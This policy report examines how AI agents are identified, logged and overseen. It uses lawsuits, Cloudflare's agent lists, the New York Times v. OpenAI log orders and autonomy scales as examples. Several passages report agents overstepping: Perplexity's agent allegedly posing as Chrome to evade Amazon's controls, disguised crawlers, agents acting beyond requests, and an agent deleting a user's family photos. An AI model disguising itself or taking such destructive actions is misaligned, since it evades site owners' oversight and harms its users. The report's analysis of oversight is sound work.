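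In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said that services offering to buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared these services to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The comparison suits a travel start-up that earns commission from airlines, but it is less convincing for a program that someone runs at home to do their own shopping.

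A rule could require agents to reveal that they are software without giving sites a right to turn them away. Heavy traffic and fraud are good reasons to require this disclosure and to limit what agents can do, but they are weaker reasons to refuse a well-behaved agent, especially if the site offers a competing one. Still, developers have reason to fear that disclosure will lead to refusal. In November 2025, Amazon blocked ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Amazon could write a rule against this agent because it uses a recognisable name. The rule is in Amazon's robots.txt file, so it isn't legally binding, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out.

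### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that AI agents must act transparently in its store. Amazon said Perplexity had tried to hide the agent by identifying Comet as Google Chrome, and had refused to change this when Amazon complained in August. Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued on November 4. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

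Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from users' accounts. It reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that the users' permission made no difference. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, according to Retail Insight Network, and overturned it on August 4.

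The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people who use agents criminals.

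Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Amazon's security concerns did not convince the court either.

The court's decision supports the view that an agent is the user's tool, but only under two hacking laws and on the evidence so far. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It also did not decide whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if the company's own servers contacted the website. A travel assistant that runs on the start-up's servers therefore has less protection than one that works through the traveller's computer.

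The ruling may also shift the legal risk to users. The law professor Eric Goldman notes, in comments published with McCarthy's article, that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might sue the user instead. He sees no easy answer, because websites need to keep out attackers but tend to claim more power than they need, and ordinary people can't check the terms of every site they visit.

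On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment details. Constantin observes that both the complaint and the block rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

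If courts enforce such contracts, Amazon could exclude agents without proving that anyone hacked it. It may have security concerns, but it also benefits when rivals stay out. EFF notes that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon, while Comet could compare prices across shops. Flight comparison could be blocked in the same way, and EFF cites an estimate that obstructing fare comparison services cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year.

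### Who decides which signed agents get in?

A small airline can't assess thousands of agents itself, so it will probably rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, keeps such lists. In August 2025 it introduced a category for agents that sign their requests. Developers apply to have their agents included, and website owners decide whether to admit those agents.

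The argument in Cloudflare's defence is that somebody has to do this work, and that a signature is better evidence of identity than an IP address or a name anyone can copy. Cloudflare's customers still make the final decision, and competitors can offer their own lists because the signing method is an open standard.

Critics object to one company having so much influence over who can use the web. A developer who isn't on the list has to persuade either Cloudflare or thousands of websites one by one. Many site owners never change the default settings, so the company that sets the defaults largely decides for them. Cloudflare also sells services for building agents, so it has a commercial interest in who gets in.

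In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks, and removed it from a list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with requests made for individual users. It warned of a two-tier internet in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools. The list worked as intended if Perplexity was hiding its traffic, but if Cloudflare was wrong, Perplexity lost its verified status without any independent review. Published criteria, written reasons and an outside appeal would make such lists more acceptable in either case. These safeguards would matter most to small developers, who can't attract as much attention as Perplexity.

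### The Let's Encrypt precedent

To keep self-run agents from being locked out, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues certificates for HTTPS. The service could connect to the software people use to run AI models, so a home user could request an ID and attach it to an agent. They leave the practical details for later work.

Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, website owners usually had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and let software renew them. It typically asks the software running a website to place a code at a particular address on the site. Finding the code there is evidence that the applicant controls the domain, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. It doesn't ask who the applicant is, so a hobbyist can meet the requirement as easily as a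 bank. Let's Encrypt is good evidence that a security measure can become almost universal without pricing out small operators.

But the process is cheap because it checks so little. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. Google replaced Chrome's padlock symbol in 2023 because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy, when nearly all phishing sites displayed it.

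A free ID for a home agent would have the same limitation. It could prove that the agent holds a particular key, which would let the airline recognise it on a later visit. It wouldn't show that the agent was safe or who would pay for its mistakes, and a spammer could request 10,000 of them. The issuer could limit each person to a few IDs, but it would then need to check people's identities, or at least that they hadn't already enrolled. Airlines that wanted more assurance would probably also ask for an audit or a registered company, which would again exclude the home user and the volunteers' model.

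Web certificates and agent IDs also identify different parties. A web certificate identifies a shop to its customers, who generally need no certificate of their own, while an agent ID identifies the customer's software to the shop. The shop's certificate reveals little beyond a domain name it already advertises, but a home user would be giving every shop new information.

### Asking for less

Governments could limit any ID requirement to agents that move large sums or contact people, as Chan and colleagues recommend. The home user's agent could then compare flights without an ID and might need one only to pay. However, an airline could still ask for more than the government requires. To protect home users, a law might also have to forbid some services from demanding IDs.

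Chan and colleagues also suggest that websites slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them. If the airline let such an agent open one page every five seconds, looking at 120 pages would take ten minutes, which hardly matters when booking a weekend trip. For concert tickets that sell out in two minutes, the same limit would in effect refuse the agent. The airline also needs a way to count requests. If it counts them by IP address, a family on one connection has to share a single allowance, while an attacker with 1,000 addresses gets 1,000 allowances. Still, rate limits address heavy traffic directly and leave the home user with a working agent.

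Another incentive is lighter liability for deployers who comply. For example, a deployer that attached valid IDs and kept proper records might have to pay for a wrong €400 ticket only if it had been careless, while other deployers would always have to pay. This would encourage deployers to use IDs without websites turning away agents that lack them. But a traveller with the wrong ticket would lose the same amount either way, and might get nothing back if the deployer had complied and been careful. Large companies would benefit most, because they can comply more cheaply.

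A fairer rule would give those who comply an advantage in proving what happened. If a deployer had no record of the purchase, a court could presume that the deployer's agent had made the mistake. A deployer with a record could use it to show otherwise, and so could someone who ran an agent at home and kept a log. The traveller would keep the right to compensation.

### Agents that never announce themselves

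None of these measures affects an agent that poses as the traveller in an ordinary browser and doesn't disclose that it is an agent. Loosemore writes that software can sometimes infer automation from a visitor's behaviour but can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised it.

His advice for agents that do declare themselves includes the rule "No signature, no entry". Suppose two travellers each run an unsigned agent at home. One agent announces that it is software, and the airline turns it away. The other clicks through the website as a person would and buys the ticket. The first agent's developer would soon remove the announcement. Fraudsters would never have included one, so the requirement would mostly burden people who meant no harm.

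Websites could respond with stricter tests for everybody, but these would block some people too. One suggestion is that visitors who fail a CAPTCHA should have to show an ID. A customer with poor eyesight might fail the CAPTCHA and have no agent ID to show.

Websites can give agents less reason to hide by offering identified agents something useful, such as faster pages or quicker refunds, while still serving unidentified ones. For risky actions, they can apply the same check to every customer. If the airline asks the traveller to confirm any €400 payment on a separate device, it doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form. A strict ID requirement makes more sense for a payment system built for agents, where software can't get in by pretending to be a person with a browser.

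## Who should be allowed to see which records?

Asking for IDs only when an agent does something risky reduces the number of records. For the remaining records, researchers propose tiered access, which lets different parties see different amounts of the same information. The airline might learn only that the traveller approved the €400 purchase, while an investigator could read the whole conversation.

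### How much detail, and how many records?

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues suggest adjusting how much detail a party sees (granularity) and how many records it can access (quantity).

Information about an agent's activity can be shared at three levels of detail. Aggregated information gives totals, such as "31 of 4,200 flights to Lisbon were booked for the wrong date". A de-identified record describes one purchase without identifying the traveller, such as a case where a user asked for 12 June and the assistant booked 5 June. An identifiable record adds the traveller's name or information that could be used to find it.

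The quantity of records a party may see also has three levels: all of them, those that match an approved search, or only a particular record that the party has a compelling reason to see. If the start-up holds two million records, a search for disputed flights might return 900, and a request about the traveller's complaint would return one.

Chan and colleagues would give each party only the records and identifying information it needs for a legitimate purpose. A researcher who studies date errors may need totals from every record but no names, while a fraud investigator may need one record with a name.

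The two settings affect each other. One de-identified conversation may reveal little, but 500 conversations under the same user code could show where someone lives, works and sees a doctor. A search can also be so narrow that a total describes only one person. If only one user flew from Lisbon to Tallinn on Tuesday, a count of that day's wheelchair requests on the route reveals whether that user made one.

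### Hiding one traveller in a total

Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a way to protect people whose data is included in published totals. A method is differentially private if its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Software usually achieves this by adding a small random error to the results.

Suppose a regulator asks how many users' assistants booked trips to the capital on the weekend of a demonstration, and the true number is 412. If the start-up released the exact total, someone who already knew about the other 411 could tell that the traveller was included. To prevent this, the start-up adds a random error before it releases the number. An error of zero is the most likely, and each step further from zero is 1.65 times less likely than the one before. The result is within six of the true number about 96% of the time, so the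 regulator still learns that the total is roughly 400.

Suppose the start-up releases the number 414. If the traveller went, the error was 2, and if not, it was 3. An error of 2 is 1.65 times as likely as an error of 3, so the number is only weak evidence that the traveller went. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance the traveller went should now put it at 62%, and no other number could raise the estimate further.

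Mathematicians write this maximum factor as e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). In the example, ε is 0.5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but larger errors.

The protection weakens as the start-up releases more totals. If it releases ten that all depend on whether the traveller went, the factors multiply to about 148, which could raise the estimate from 50% to over 99%. The start-up therefore has to limit how many questions it answers. Errors of this size also make small counts useless, since a true count of 2 could come out as 5. They are only big enough to hide one person, so they don't hide a large company's sales. Totals also can't be used to find out why one assistant booked the wrong Friday.

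### Who would see what after the weekend trip?

For the flight and the hotel, the rule of minimum access could work like this:

| Party | What it would see | Condition | Why it needs this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | The assistant's identifier, the start-up's name and proof of approval for €400 | Automatic with the purchase | To check the payment and report faults |
| Booking company, which runs the second agent | The hotel request, its spending limit and its own agents' logs | Automatic, for this job only | To do the job and investigate its own mistakes |
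| Travel start-up | The full record, stored under a user code | Assigned staff may open it after a complaint or fault | To find the cause and arrange a refund |
| Model provider | Recent requests without names, and parts of older records | Automatic for recent requests, on request after an incident for older ones | To detect misuse and faults in the model |
| Regulator | Totals and incident reports, then de-identified or named records | Stated reasons for individual records, independent approval for names | To find patterns and enforce the rules |
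| Court | Records relevant to the dispute, with names where they matter | An order, after both sides have argued | To decide who owes what |

In the IDs paper, Chan and colleagues distinguish primary parties, which receive an ID by dealing with the agent, from secondary parties, such as auditors, which get it from someone else or from records. Software can apply fixed rules to the airline and the booking company because the requirements of each purchase are known. When a regulator asks for records, a person has to judge the reasons for the request.

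Incident reports could follow the same approach. Ezell and colleagues propose that a report name the exact version of the system and describe the tools involved, and that investigators be able to ask for internal documents and the complete logs. After a severe incident, investigators might also examine the model itself, either at the developer's offices or through a specially built interface.

### Who decides a contested request?

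Suppose the airline suspects the traveller of lying to get a refund and asks the start-up for the conversation, but the start-up refuses. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifiable information only if the requester shows a compelling need, a third-party adjudicator approves, or both. They don't say who the adjudicator would be.

Neither the start-up nor the airline should decide alone who sees the record. The start-up may be hiding its own mistake, and the airline may be looking for private details it could use to pressure the traveller. An ombudsman, like those who handle complaints against banks, could settle ordinary disputes cheaply, and either side could appeal to a court. The ombudsman could read the conversation and tell the airline only which date the traveller had asked for. Meanwhile, the start-up would have to preserve the record, and the traveller should have a chance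 to object.

### The ChatGPT logs

The best-documented dispute over access to AI records concerns a chatbot, ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations joined later. The plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT logs to see how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company had promised users it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days.

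In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve every log. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without an order. On May 13, she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

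The order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. If a travel start-up used the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to preserve its travellers' requests because of a dispute about newspaper articles. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force that June despite OpenAI's privacy objections, Law360 reports. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) generally ended the duty to preserve new data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts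 linked to nearly 90 websites that the news organisations had named.

The two sides then fought over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over:

| Date | Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The news organisations propose a sample of this size |
| July 2025 | 120 million | They ask the court for a smaller sample |
| August 2025 | 20 million | They select a sample of the size OpenAI had offered |
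| October 2025 | Perhaps 200 to 1,200 | OpenAI offers only the conversations in the sample that relate to their articles |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Wang orders OpenAI to produce the whole sample |
| March 2026 | 88 million more | Wang orders OpenAI to produce logs from before it began filtering out copied text |

The range for October comes from the news organisations' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant. The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and included none from business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports the order for 88 million more.

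In her November 7 order, Wang wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why users needed more protection than its "exhaustive de-identification" and an existing protective order, which limits how the parties may use evidence. She also cited another copyright case, in which a judge ordered Anthropic to produce a whole sample of five million records.

OpenAI (2025) challenged the order in a court filing on November 24. It argued that a keyword search would find everything the news organisations needed, and cited a case about a weight-loss app in which a judge had ordered a keyword search and refused to release the other chats. It also argued that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its whole sample, and warned that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

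Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations unrelated to the articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Stein also found no rule that required Wang to choose the least intrusive method. He distinguished the chats from secretly recorded telephone calls because users had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI.

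National Law Review also points out that under OpenAI's offer, the company under investigation would run the search, so the other side couldn't check whether it missed anything. This is a general weakness of access through approved searches. An independent expert could run both sides' searches on the company's computers and release only the matches and totals, though those results would have been less useful for judging how people use ChatGPT in general.

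OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the news organisations complained that OpenAI had made billions of redactions, hiding the names of newspapers and journalists and making the logs harder to search. In the redaction experiment described earlier, removing identities also destroyed evidence that investigators needed.

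OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The case shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete records. A company can reduce that risk by storing less, but can't eliminate it for records it needs to keep. The lawsuit also affected millions of users who weren't parties to it, and Wang refused to let one ChatGPT user join the case to object.

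### What can regulators demand?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a competent authority access to the logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep confidential information secret. Deployers, which may hold the more informative logs, must cooperate with the authorities.

The Act requires the authority to explain why it wants the logs, but doesn't require an independent person to approve the request first. It also doesn't specify when totals or de-identified records would be enough. A rule for agents could fill both gaps. The Act's duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work.

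### What can researchers see?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an outside adjudicator decides which researchers get access to unpublished data. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, have been able to apply for data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, need the data and can protect it. They must also disclose who funds them and publish their results free of charge.

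The national regulator in the platform's home country decides whether a researcher can have access to the platform's data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Similar rules for AI agents would let a researcher compare booking errors across several travel assistants without each company choosing who studies it.

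But a right to data does little for researchers if a company obstructs their access. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Researchers may also receive bad data without knowing it. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had shared with researchers left out about half of its American users. Researchers who study agents would therefore need an auditor to check samples against the company's own records.

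### Can investigators find the cause without assigning blame?

Under international rules, air accident investigators try to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. They can examine flight data and cockpit recordings that the public never receives. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

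For less serious events, NASA runs a confidential reporting system and removes names from the reports. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Both arrangements encourage people to tell the truth. Similar arrangements would be useful for AI, since Ezell and colleagues find that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn from incidents. An independent safety board could read an agent's full record, including its reasoning text, and publish the cause of an incident without the user's details.

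Aviation investigators can also lack the records they need. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Boeing couldn't find records of the panel's earlier removal at the factory. That June, the safety board ended Boeing's access to its investigative information because Boeing had shared unpublished details with journalists.

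Accident reports aren't kept completely separate from blame, either. In 2014, an English appeal court let relatives of a man who died in a plane crash use the official accident report in their claim.

Passengers can accept this separation more easily because international law makes airlines pay for injuries up to a limit, whoever was at fault. Users of AI agents have no comparable protection. If a safety board's findings about the hotel booking were secret or unusable in court, the traveller might have no other way to prove who caused the €220 loss. A safety board for agents should therefore leave the original records available to courts, even if nobody can use its conclusions there.

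### What happens after disclosure?

A company can limit who it gives a record to, but it has less control over what recipients do with it. In the IDs paper, Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach or legal investigation could expose information the deployer never meant to share. After Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations, other plaintiffs asked to inspect all of them. In 2020, journalists published an investigation based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports leaked from FinCEN, which had promised banks confidentiality.

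Users may also have agreed to more than they realise. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Letting people search records on a secure computer is safer than sending them copies. The computer can log every search and block downloads, though it can't stop someone from remembering or photographing what they see.

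Tiered access also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the records. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says they also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. Whether or not the accusations are true, a company under investigation has a reason to disclose too little. For the most serious incidents, an independent custodian should take a copy of the records as soon as an investigation starts.

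### What can the person harmed see?

The table above covers the airline, the regulator and the court, but not the traveller. In the EU, the traveller can use data protection law to request a copy of their personal data, which the start-up must normally provide free within a month. That may be enough to show which hotel they asked for. But the start-up can withhold parts that would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets, and those parts might include the standing instructions that caused the mistake.

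People harmed by someone else's agent have fewer ways to get its records. Under the EU AI Act, a job applicant whom a hiring agent rejects will be able to ask the employer for an explanation, but that right doesn't cover the log. A shopkeeper who loses €220 to a stranger's agent may not even know whom to ask. English courts can order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to reveal who was responsible, but the legal fees could easily exceed €220.

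A fair scheme would give injured people their own level of access. If the shopkeeper could show a credible loss, the deployer would have to provide the part of the record about that transaction, but not the user's other conversations. It could withhold the user's name if it handled the claim itself. If it refused, the shopkeeper could go to the ombudsman without suing first.

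## How much visibility should each kind of agent carry?

Some agents may not need to keep records that outsiders could ask for. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of information about an agent should grow with the risk of what it does. A regulator applying this principle has to consider how autonomously an agent works and how much its actions matter.

### Autonomy and stakes

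A photo-sorting agent puts a user's pictures into albums without asking anyone. A payment agent prepares a company's bank transfers, including one of €1 million, and an employee approves each one. A trading agent buys and sells shares all day without supervision. The travel assistant buys the €400 flight after the traveller confirms it.

A regulator that looked only at autonomy would treat the photo sorter like the trading agent and be more lenient with the agent that moves €1 million. One that looked only at the size of each action might ignore the trading agent, because its trades are small.

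To illustrate how the two measures combine, suppose that each agent makes a mistake in one out of 1,000 actions, that a mistake costs the full amount, and that an attentive person catches nine out of ten mistakes.

| Agent | Amount at stake | Does a person check? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorter | Almost nothing | No | Almost nothing |
| Travel assistant | €400 | Yes | €0.04 per flight |
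| Payment agent | €1 million | Yes | €100 per transfer |
| Trading agent | 2,000 trades of €500 a day | No | €1,000 a day |

The payment agent and the trading agent both handle €1 million, but the trading agent, which is unsupervised, loses ten times as much on average. Its losses build up in small amounts that someone could notice and stop, so it needs real-time monitoring that can halt it. One bad transfer by the payment agent could bankrupt the company, so the company needs a reliable record of who approved each transfer.

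Supervision alone doesn't justify running an agent without activity records. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as acting beyond the user's request. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, and 453 of the incidents involved low autonomy. These counts don't show whether low-autonomy or high-autonomy agents fail more often, because nobody knows how many of each were in use.

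### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. For the travel assistant, the levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the trip gets booked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller does the planning, and the assistant helps when asked |
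| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the traveller can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads and asks about preferences. The traveller can request changes but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as pay |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant does everything. The traveller can only watch the log or switch it off |

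Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs calculations in the background all day.

Other scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, one of which runs from systems that can perform a single automated task to systems that perform all tasks without oversight. The photo sorter would be at the bottom of that scale but at level 5 of Feng and colleagues'. A law with special rules for "highly autonomous" agents would have to specify which scale applies.

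### How autonomous are today's agents?

Staufer and colleagues rated the 30 leading agents in their index on the five-level scale. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, because an event such as a new email could start them without anyone present. Like the rest of the index, these ratings are based on public information rather than tests.

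Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to about 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, which Anthropic thinks may be because the number of users doubled and their work became more varied.

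Anthropic also had Claude score actions by its business customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. This supports treating autonomy and stakes separately. But cryptocurrency trading for profit scored only 2.2 for risk, so a regulator that relied on these scores might place the trading agent close to the photo sorter. Anthropic presents the scores only as rough comparisons.

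### One agent at several levels

The same product can work at very different levels. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent can answer a question at level 1 and act on websites at level 4 in the same chat window, so users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

The user matters too. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is, so a test before release can't show this.

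*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve all of an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. In the earlier example, if the employee caught only one mistake in ten instead of nine, the average loss on a €1 million transfer would rise from €100 to €900. The paper recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. A company can also test whether reviewers notice wrong proposals by inserting some, which it blocks before they take effect.

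Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Assessors would first run the agent without help, then add more user involvement until it completed enough tasks. The test partly measures competence, since an agent that never asked for help and often failed wouldn't qualify as level 5. The developer would also have to renew the certificate whenever it changed the agent's tools, model or surroundings, which could be expensive for a product that changes every week. Recording the settings with each important action would be cheaper. An investigator could then find out whether the traveller had switched off confirmations before the assistant bought the flight.

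### A sample ladder

The table below illustrates how requirements could grow with risk. No regulator has adopted it, and the storage periods are judgements.

| Agent | Identifier | Record | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorter that can't delete anything | None | List of changes, on the user's device | 30 days | The user |
| Travel assistant buying a €400 flight | A different code for each seller, with the start-up's name | Request, booking, price and approval | Until 60 days after the trip | The traveller, and assigned start-up staff after a complaint |
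| Payment agent moving €1 million | Instance ID bound to the company | Instructions, payee, approver and what the approver saw | Five years | The company and its auditors. The bank sees the approval |
| Unsupervised trading agent | Instance ID bound to the firm, with links to its other agents | Every order, with inputs, settings and model version | Five years | The firm. The regulator sees large positions automatically and other records on request |

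American banks generally apply the same five-year period to their own records. For the payment agent, the ladder emphasises evidence of approval, because a person is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. For the trading agent, it requires enough detail to reconstruct decisions that nobody watched.

The EU's AI Act instead classifies systems by intended use, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but greater autonomy alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. The Act's logging duties would generally cover a hiring agent even if a recruiter approved every decision, but would probably apply to none of the four agents here. Financial law may still require records from the trading firm.

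Some other frameworks do refer to autonomy or identity. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends unique identifiers for agents, whereas the sample ladder doesn't require one for the photo sorter.

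### How US regulators identify large traders

American futures regulators have long used thresholds to decide which traders to identify. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. Someone who controls enough contracts may be able to manipulate the price, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires brokers to report large positions every day.

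The threshold for wheat is 150 contracts, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the rules. If a trader holds at least that many for one delivery month when the market closes, the broker reports the trader's entire position in wheat, including delivery months below the threshold. The broker also identifies the people who own and control the account. The CFTC can then ask the trader about related accounts and the purpose of the trading.

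If a trader holds 90 December wheat contracts in one account and 80 in another at the same broker, the broker must add them together and report 170. This requirement appears in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), under *Reports by Reporting Markets, Futures Commission Merchants, Clearing Members, and Foreign Brokers*.

If the accounts are at different brokers, neither broker sees a position above 150. Under eCFR's *Reports by Traders*, the trader still counts as having a single position of 170, so the trader must keep detailed records and answer a demand from the CFTC within one business day. But the CFTC makes such demands infrequently, and only when it suspects that it is missing something.

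A trader can also disrupt a market without holding anything when it closes. The CFTC's *Ownership and Control Reports, Forms 102/102S, 40/40S, and 71* (2013) therefore added a threshold for the number of contracts an account trades in a day. That threshold is currently 250 contracts in one product under a temporary exemption, according to MIAX Futures' *Large Trader and Ownership & Control Reporting Advisory*. The trading agent would need a similar rule, since it could make thousands of trades and sell everything by evening.

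The law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose individual traders' positions, so the agency publishes totals. It can also raise or lower the reporting thresholds to balance the information it needs against the cost of reporting. In July 2026 it ended routine large-trader reports for physical commodity swaps, a related kind of contract, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026).

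A similar rule for agents could leave most users unidentified and add up the activity of all the agents that one person or company controls. It would work best for trading and payments, which pass through regulated firms that can count them. Nobody can count all the messages that one person's agents post across the web.

### What a ladder can miss

Small actions can add up to a lot of harm. If a faulty update made 200,000 travel assistants overpay by €5 each, travellers would lose €1 million without any purchase looking unusual. A threshold for each agent would miss this, even if it applied to the total of a traveller's purchases. The start-up would also have to watch totals for each version of its product and investigate a sudden rise in prices or complaints.

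Users may learn how much harm an agent can do only after it has acted. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The photo sorter is on the lowest rung of the sample ladder only because it can't delete anything. If an update let it remove duplicates, it would need a fuller record and a way to restore deleted pictures, even though its users would still think of it as a photo sorter.

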